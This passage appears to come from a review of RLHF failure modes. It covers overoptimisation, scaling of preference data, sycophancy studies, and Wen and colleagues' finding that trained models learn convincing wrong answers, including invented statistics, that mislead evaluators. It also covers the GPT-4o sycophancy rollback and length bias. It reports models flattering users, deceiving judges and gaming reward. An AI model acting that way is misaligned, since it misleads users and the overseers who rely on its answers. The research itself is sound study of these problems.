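Laboratories that collect new comparisons in rounds usually change too much else at once to isolate the rounds' effect on overoptimisation. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds with a gold model in place of people. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. They repeated nearly every experiment with eight random seeds.

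The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, if each round's policy started from the SFT model, the gold reward stayed above that level even at high divergences, however the comparisons were chosen. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

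Wolf and colleagues tested three ways of using the accumulated comparisons: keeping only the latest round, sampling an equal number from every round, and pooling everything. Pooling worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Part of its advantage comes from having more data, since it gave the fourth reward model about 4,000 comparisons and the other two methods gave it 1,000. Using newer comparisons also helped. A reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 did much better than the first-round model, which had the same number.

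The first round may look unusually bad in this experiment. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons before they did much better than chance, and Wolf and colleagues collected only half that many per round. A developer who starts with a large data set may have less to gain from later rounds.

Keeping the old reward models and averaging either their scores or their parameters had no clear benefit over using only the newest one. However, ensembles improved substantially with reward models of 160 million parameters and nearly matched pooling by the fourth round.

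Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each new policy from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, damage from overoptimisation carried over, and improved reward models didn't reliably repair it. In one such set of runs, the average gold reward didn't rise above its original level in the third or fourth round. Starting from a mixture of the old and new parameters gave steadier progress but couldn't recover the worst runs.

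Average scores also failed to show some of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, and found that the gap between them grew again at high KL divergence in every round.

### How much do more comparisons help?

A developer can also delay overoptimisation by buying more comparisons, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much this helps. They found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data.

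Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a formula. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence a policy may spend, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}.$$

The smaller of ln M and K sets the limit. A policy needs a large data set to move far, but it can't use everything in that data set if it moves only a short distance. K should therefore grow in step with ln M, so ten times as many comparisons justify only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 more nats. For best-of-n, whose KL divergence is close to ln n − 1 when n is large, this means n should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

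The formula comes from a simplified model of the task. There is a large pool of possible answers, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. A policy sees M comparisons between answers from the pool, then a prompt, and chooses an answer that suits it. Aouad and colleagues prove that the policy's average gain over one that knows nothing about the rewards is at most

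$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof sets two separate limits:

1. **The limit from K.** The cheapest way to raise the average of a normally distributed reward by g is to shift the whole distribution upwards, which costs g²/(2s²) nats. With K nats to spend, the gain is at most s√(2K).
2. **The limit from M.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy has no information about any other answer, so choosing one gives only an average reward. The best of N independent normal draws is, on average, no more than s√(2 ln N) above the mean. Allowing for the randomness in which answers suit the prompt gives s√(2 ln(1+2pM)).

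To show that a policy can come close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues pick about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once. This takes at most M comparisons and gives the complete ranking if the labels are exact. The policy then takes about eᴷ random answers that suit the prompt and returns the highest-ranked one, which is a form of best-of-n. Since ln √M is half of ln M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit when K and M are large. With noisy labels, they rank each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, and the loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero as the set of answers grows.

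The theory is better at explaining why gains stop than why they reverse. The proxy in the proof scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy harder than the data supports brings no further gain in gold reward, but doesn't reduce it. The falls that Gao and colleagues measured can occur only if the proxy has systematic errors.

Aouad and colleagues then tested the formula on language models:

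1. A small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from users of Chatbot Arena.
2. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, acting as the gold model, labelled 300 pairs of answers per prompt.
3. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.
4. Each proxy selected from 8,192 new answers to each of 128 other prompts. The researchers recorded the highest average gold reward reached for any n, and fitted four formulas to the results.

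They also repeated the selection step by reweighting the sampled answers by exp(reward/λ), which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. Each formula had the form a + b·f(M), with two adjustable numbers. The table shows the share of the variation that each explained (R²) in four of the ten settings:

| Proxy and labels | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
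| 0.6B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, exact labels, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish much less clearly between the proposed √(ln M) and plain ln M. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured √(ln M) for the two larger proxies but couldn't distinguish between the two formulas for the smallest, which had 0.6 billion parameters. With noisy labels, which differed from the exact ones about a third of the time, ln M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

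Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns from more comparisons. Increasing the number of comparisons (M) 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. The gold reward doesn't necessarily rise by 40%, because the fitted constant a shifts the whole curve. If the same curve continued to 30 million comparisons, that further 100-fold increase would add 59% as much gold reward as the first 500-fold increase did. Under plain ln M, it would add 74% as much.

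Several features of the test limit how far these figures apply to RLHF. No people labelled the comparisons, and no policy was trained, since best-of-n and reweighting only select from existing answers. PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a developer can't set a KL budget for PPO directly from ln M. The fits also concern the height of the peak, so the advice on setting K rests mainly on the theory.

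Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the test also varied the number of prompts along with the amount of data, from 2 prompts in the smallest data set to 1,000 in the largest. A reward model trained on two prompts will generalise poorly to others, however many comparisons it has for each. The measured curve may therefore reflect the benefit of adding prompts more than the benefit of adding comparisons per prompt.

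Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) did train policies in *Does RLHF Scale?*, and they also found diminishing returns. More data and more varied data improved their reward models. During policy training, sampling more answers per prompt helped at first but soon stopped helping, and larger reward models brought only modest gains. Larger policies gained less from a fixed reward model, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Hou, Du and colleagues conclude that extra computation brings smaller improvements in RLHF than in pretraining.

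Training the policy on more prompts doesn't always help either. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) selected the most useful of its newly collected prompts for PPO. Raising the share selected from 10% to 20% or 50% made the trained model noticeably worse, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts.

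## Why do models trained on human approval flatter and mislead?

Overoptimisation depends on errors in the reward model, but even a reward model that copied its judges perfectly would reward whatever they wrongly approve of. The 2017 robot that only appeared to grasp an object got its reward this way. Language models have shown two similar failings. One is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. The other is giving wrong answers that people find hard to recognise as wrong.

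### How often do people prefer agreement to the truth?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more if the user claimed to have written it. When the user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

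To find out whether training on human comparisons could have caused this flattery, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used those features to predict which answer people preferred. Its predictions were right 71% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers also won more often.

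A more direct test used 266 common misconceptions. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, and the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored three kinds of reply: a convincing answer that agreed, a bare correction, and a correction that explained the mistake. It scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

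The 95% partly reflects how unhelpful a bare correction is. The agreeing answers were also unusually persuasive, because each was the one another reward model rated highest out of 4,096 attempts. These figures therefore show how the reward model scores very persuasive flattery, which a well-optimised policy might produce, rather than ordinary answers.

Crowdworkers without internet access also compared the agreeing answers with the explained corrections. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to somebody else, so wanting to hear their own views confirmed probably doesn't fully explain why they sometimes chose the agreeing answer. On hard questions, some of them probably couldn't tell which answer was true.

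Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model with best-of-n made the language model less likely to repeat a user's mistakes, but doing so with reinforcement learning made it more likely to repeat them. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

### When does training increase agreement?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes agreement more common. Let g be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/λ) and divides by Z, so its average value of g is

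$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[g\,e^{r/\lambda}\big]}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\big].$$

Subtracting the reference policy's average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\lambda}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

Z is always positive, so training raises the share of agreeing answers exactly when agreement correlates positively with exponentiated reward among the reference policy's answers. The same formula holds if g records any other behaviour.

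Suppose that 40% of the reference policy's answers endorse a user's false belief. Each of these earns a reward of 1, and each correction earns 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge would then choose the endorsement over the correction 62% of the time, which is a fairly mild preference. Training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by exp(0.5/λ):

| KL weight λ | Share of answers endorsing the false belief |
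|---|---|
| No training | 40% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

If endorsements started at 1% of responses, λ = 0.25 would raise their share to only 7%. Best-of-4 would raise a starting share of 40% to 87%, because it returns an endorsement unless all four samples are corrections.

Average rewards alone can predict the direction of change only when optimisation is weak, because exponentiation gives extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose that corrections always earn 1, while 90% of endorsements earn 0.5 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, earn 2. Endorsements earn less on average, and with λ = 1 their share of responses falls from 40% to 35%. With stronger optimisation, at λ = 0.25, their share rises to 79%. A developer who checked only a lightly trained version would conclude that training reduced sycophancy.

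Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in average reward to judges' comparisons of an agreeing answer with a correcting one. If judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the difference depends on the average log-odds of the agreeing answer winning, not simply on how often it wins. Judges could favour agreement in most pairs and still produce a higher average reward for correction if they reject a few of the agreeing answers almost unanimously.

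The researchers then measured how common the problem is. For each of several thousand prompts containing a user's mistaken belief or an unjustified challenge, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to agree with the user and 64 with an instruction to correct the user. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest. Some of this may reflect style, since the instruction to agree could also produce a warmer or more confident tone.

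As n grew in best-of-n sampling, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had earned more reward and less common on the others, as predicted. This explains how the same training can reduce sycophancy on most questions and increase it on a large minority. A Llama 3 policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT starting point, though this compares only one pair of models.

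### A penalty on agreement

Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. Among all policies that endorse it no more often than the reference policy does, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. The penalty that produces it is

$$\max\left\{0,\;\lambda\,\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r/\lambda}\mid g=1]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r/\lambda}\mid g=0]}\right\}.$$

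In the first example, this equals 0.5 at every λ, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and returns the share to 40%. It doesn't lower the share further, so a reference policy that was already sycophantic stays that way.

Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score made best-of-n sampling less sycophantic. The penalty is hard to apply in practice because it needs a detector for agreement and a way to know that the user is wrong. A policy trained against a faulty detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, for example by selective framing.

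### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used questions with known answers so they could compare what people approved of with what was correct. They trained two models with PPO, each with about 7 billion parameters. One read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs for APPS, a set of programming problems.

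For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models: a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and a specialised one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of passage. For programming, they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

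New evaluators then judged 250 questions per task. Experienced readers had 3 minutes for each reading question, and computer science and engineering students had 10 minutes for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the verdicts a good deal:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
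|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

With the specialised reward model, the evaluators did worse than random guessing. They hadn't put in less effort. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

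Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss because they contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more believable. In one argument, the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. In one case, its program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

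Wen and colleagues also trained the models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the problem came from the reward and not from PPO. The programming reward was deliberately crude, so the reading results are better evidence about ordinary RLHF. Even there, the experiment doesn't separate the judges' weaknesses from the reward model's errors in copying their judgments. It does show that what the policy learned from the reward model also misled people who had no part in training it.

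Training makes convincing wrong answers more common because they receive higher rewards than unconvincing ones, so the model need not intend to deceive anyone to produce these results. A detector that had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on these programs.

### When judges can't check the answer

Human judgement is a useful training signal only as long as people can usually tell good answers from bad. The Bradley-Terry model makes this precise. If judges choose the correct answer over a wrong one with probability q, the correct answer's reward is ln(q/(1−q)) higher. Suppose that the reference policy gives each answer half the time, and a developer trains it with λ = 0.25:

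| How often judges choose the correct answer | Reward advantage of the correct answer | Share of correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 97% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 31% |
| 30% | −0.85 | 3% |

When judges prefer the correct answer to a wrong one 70% of the time, training removes nearly all the wrong answers. At 50%, their comparisons contain no information about correctness, so tone, confidence or agreement with the user determines which answer gets the higher reward. Below 50%, training favours the wrong answer, and optimising harder makes the result worse. Collecting more labels of the same kind only measures the judges' mistaken preference more precisely.

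Harder tasks lower q. A reader with three minutes can't check a long argument against a long passage, and a programmer with ten minutes can't test every unusual input. Better models can also lower q on the same task, because their wrong answers contain fewer obvious mistakes. Developers may not notice, since they usually judge progress by the win rate with human judges, which also rises when a model becomes more convincing.

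### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI met the same problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to the underlying model, GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs ratings probably made matters worse because they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the failure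 to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

Before release, standard evaluations showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable test results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

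The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward, it measured whether users liked the answers. A model that had learned to please users would do well on both. Only the testers were judging something else. OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

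### How sycophantic were models in 2026?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models from five companies with 3,298 messages designed to draw out agreement. They counted agreement only when it was inappropriate, such as when a model endorsed a claim that needed correction. The rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 points on average. The increase was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus but 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, an older model. A profile of someone else had little effect. Assistants that remember their users may therefore be more sycophantic than tests without personal information suggest.

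Longer arguments produce much worse results. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who raised a new objection at every turn for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse when the tested model asserted the false premise as its own view. Half of the 200 conversations began with a factual mistake and half with a stereotype:

| Model | Factual mistake, within 5 turns | Factual mistake, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
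|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |

Between 2% and 8% of the questions counted in the factual figures are ones the model had not answered correctly initially. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, so its own scores may be biased. A person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

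Few of these collapses happened because the model lacked the correct answer. Where the researchers could read the model's written reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the collapses they analysed. In one conversation, a user insisted to DeepSeek V4 Pro that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The model's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but its reply agreed without the correction.

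These tests don't show how much of the sycophancy comes from human preference data, because the companies don't publish enough about their training. But sycophancy varies widely between models, so developers have considerable control over it. Reducing it can go too far. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which were too discouraging or moralising.

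### Is the fault in the data or in approval as a target?

If the fault is in the data, better comparisons should fix it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer some support for this. They had a language model grade how strongly each answer in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

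| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless because the users were right. When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, people on Chatbot Arena strongly favoured answers that took the user's side. Community Alignment's annotators, who were recruited in five countries to capture differences in values, slightly favoured answers that didn't. The preference can therefore reverse depending on who judges and what they think their task is. Chatbot Arena's voters write the prompts they judge, so their stronger preference for agreement fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people are more likely to reward agreement when the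 belief is their own. This is weak support, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

Even a small preference for agreeable answers could have a large effect after training. In Anthropic's data, when one answer was more agreeable than the other, it was preferred 59% of the time. If that preference applied equally to false beliefs, training with λ = 0.25 would raise the share of endorsements in the earlier example from 40% to 73%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the three datasets, so their results don't show how much of the preference a policy would learn.

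Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't remove the problem if the model is still told to reward answers that win approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 desirable qualities as likely to encourage sycophancy and had Claude Opus write grading criteria for them. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with criteria that emphasised each quality and, separately, with criteria that emphasised its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasised the qualities and 36.9% when they emphasised the opposites. The gap is modest, but it appeared for all 20 qualities and grew throughout training.

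Other evidence suggests that the problem lies in approval itself. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. People whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again, but those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports on a study in *Science* with 2,405 participants. After a single conversation with a flattering AI, people were more certain they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted the AI more.

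The raters accurately reported what they liked, so collecting more of their ratings would teach a model the same preferences more reliably. Developers can correct for this by asking for something other than approval. Sharma and colleagues inserted a request for truthful answers into the conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored, and best-of-n then chose less sycophantic answers without any new data. The reward model had evidently learned something about truth but gave it too little weight in its ordinary scores.

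Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, goes further, arguing that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy because agreement will always correlate with what people call better. Cheng proposes that judges instead identify what is wrong with an answer. That could reduce flattery, but it doesn't help when judges can't find the mistake. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators whether each answer was correct, not whether they liked it, and the evaluators still approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers on the reading task.

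Flattery therefore looks easier to fix, since developers can change whom they ask and what they ask for. Preventing misleading answers to hard questions requires judges who can find out the truth. In Skywork AI's labelling experiment, giving people search engines and other tools produced most of the benefit of human checking, but searching can't settle questions that nobody has answered yet.

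## Why do their answers grow longer and more alike?

Judges often prefer longer answers as well as agreeable ones, and length is much easier to measure than flattery. Models usually write more after RLHF, and their answers to the same prompt become more similar. The extra length comes mainly from what reward models learn from comparisons. The loss of variety has several causes, some of which act before RLHF begins.

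### How much of the gain is length?

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical forum answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences. They sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin. Answers in the same bin have nearly the same length, so length explains almost none of the gain within a bin. The rest of the improvement came from a shift towards longer answers.

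They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5, whatever they say. OpenAI models stood in for human judges:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
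| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, PPO with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT, longest of 8 SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain, because few answers from before and after PPO were similar in length. Tripling the KL weight kept the lengths closer together, and the share was then 15%.

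The length formula did about as well as the learned reward models, but the judges responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens but won less often than the 118-token answers of the policy trained on the formula. Without a KL penalty, that policy won only 53% of the time on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. The experiment therefore doesn't show that RLHF changes only style, but it does show that a higher win rate is poor evidence that a reward model has learned anything beyond length.

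The data favored longer answers only mildly, with the longer one winning 56% of comparisons in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. But if a long and a short answer start out equally likely and judges choose the long one 56% of the time, the best policy at λ = 0.1 gives the long one about 92% of the time. The reward models had also learned length more thoroughly than other signs of quality. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72. In most comparisons, the reward models gave the two answers similar scores, and most of their confident mistakes came from scoring the longer answer higher.

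### Separating length from quality

Singhal and colleagues tried to remove this bias by balancing the comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked well on Stack, where the new policy wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time, even though the reward model's accuracy had fallen from 70% to 62%. On WebGPT, balancing lowered accuracy from 62% to 53%, barely above chance, and on RLCD the reward model still favoured long answers almost as strongly. When they subtracted a length penalty from the reward instead, PPO failed to raise the reward on two of the three datasets. No remedy worked on all three, and Rafailov and colleagues found that correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation under DPO either.

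Length can also be taken out of the evaluation. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\big(a + b\,\tanh(\Delta/s) + c\big),$$

where a is the model's general advantage over the baseline, Δ is how much longer its answer is, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and c adjusts for the instruction. Setting Δ to zero estimates how often the model would win with answers of equal length. Suppose that a = 0.2, b = 0.8 and c = 0, and that the model's answers are one standard deviation longer. The ordinary win rate is 69%, and the length-controlled one is 55%.

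On AlpacaEval, one version of GPT-4 won against its own normal answers 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Controlling for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF fell the most places in the ranking, as one would expect if their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

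Some of what the correction removes may be real quality, because readers often want a fuller answer. AlpacaEval originally didn't correct for length because people in its data also tended to prefer longer answers. On Stack's technical questions, picking the longest of eight SFT answers won 57% of the time, perhaps because longer answers explained more. The regression treats an extra step in a set of instructions the same as an extra paragraph of padding. A length-controlled score helps catch models that win by writing more, but it doesn't show how long answers should be.

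### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Public leaderboards give developers a reason to optimise for votes directly. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Meta's Llama 4 ranked second there in April 2025, but the ranked version was a chat variant that differed from the model Meta released for download.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the Arena in one month before the release. The Arena let a few companies test many variants at once and publish only the best score, and it did not guarantee that the ranked version matched the public one.

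When a company picks the highest-scoring of several model variants, that score is inflated even if the variants are equally good. If 27 identical models each get a rating with a random error of about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, which corresponds to winning 53% of votes against an exact copy. If the variants differ in style, the company also selects the style that voters like best.

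Access to the votes also helps. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on Arena Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They recommended that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but that doesn't weaken the case for publishing every score.

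### Why answers become more alike

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT and RLHF versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4 judged the RLHF answers better on both familiar and unfamiliar material. RLHF lost much less quality than SFT on instructions with several connected steps, the hardest of the unfamiliar tests, but both lost about the same amount when the models moved from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news.

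RLHF also reduced variety. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and found that the RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, and its summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. They found no clear difference on general instructions, possibly because their measures work best on short texts.

The RLHF objective explains part of this, because strong optimisation turns small differences in reward into large differences in frequency. Suppose a model is equally likely to tell any of ten jokes about coffee before RLHF, and one joke's reward is 0.3 higher than the others'. With a KL weight of λ = 0.1, the best policy tells that joke 69% of the time, and with λ = 0.05, 98% of the time. With no KL penalty, it would tell only that joke. The formula for the best policy implies that a higher KL weight preserves variety, but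 when Kirk and colleagues raised it, both variety and quality fell, so the formula does not fully describe what PPO does in practice.

Labellers' taste for familiar text may add to the effect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typical text:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

Substituting this into the formula for the best policy gives

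$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1+\alpha/\lambda}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Any positive α makes common answers more common, even among answers of equal quality. If the reference policy produces one joke 80% of the time and an equally good one 20% of the time, the odds favor the first joke 4:1. When α equals λ, the exponent is 2, so those odds rise to 16:1 and the first joke's share rises to 94%.

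To test for the bonus, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer with equal correctness ratings. Labellers gave higher helpfulness ratings to answers that were more probable under a base model. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates use the average log-probability per token, so they can't be put directly into the formula, which uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The pairs were also matched only on correctness. More probable text tends to be more coherent, which is a good reason to prefer it, so part of the estimate may reflect quality.

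Much of the loss of variety happens before training on comparisons, so labellers' taste can't explain all of it. Zhang and colleagues measured how much Tülu 3 70B's poems differed from one another at each stage of its training. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the fall came from supervised fine-tuning.

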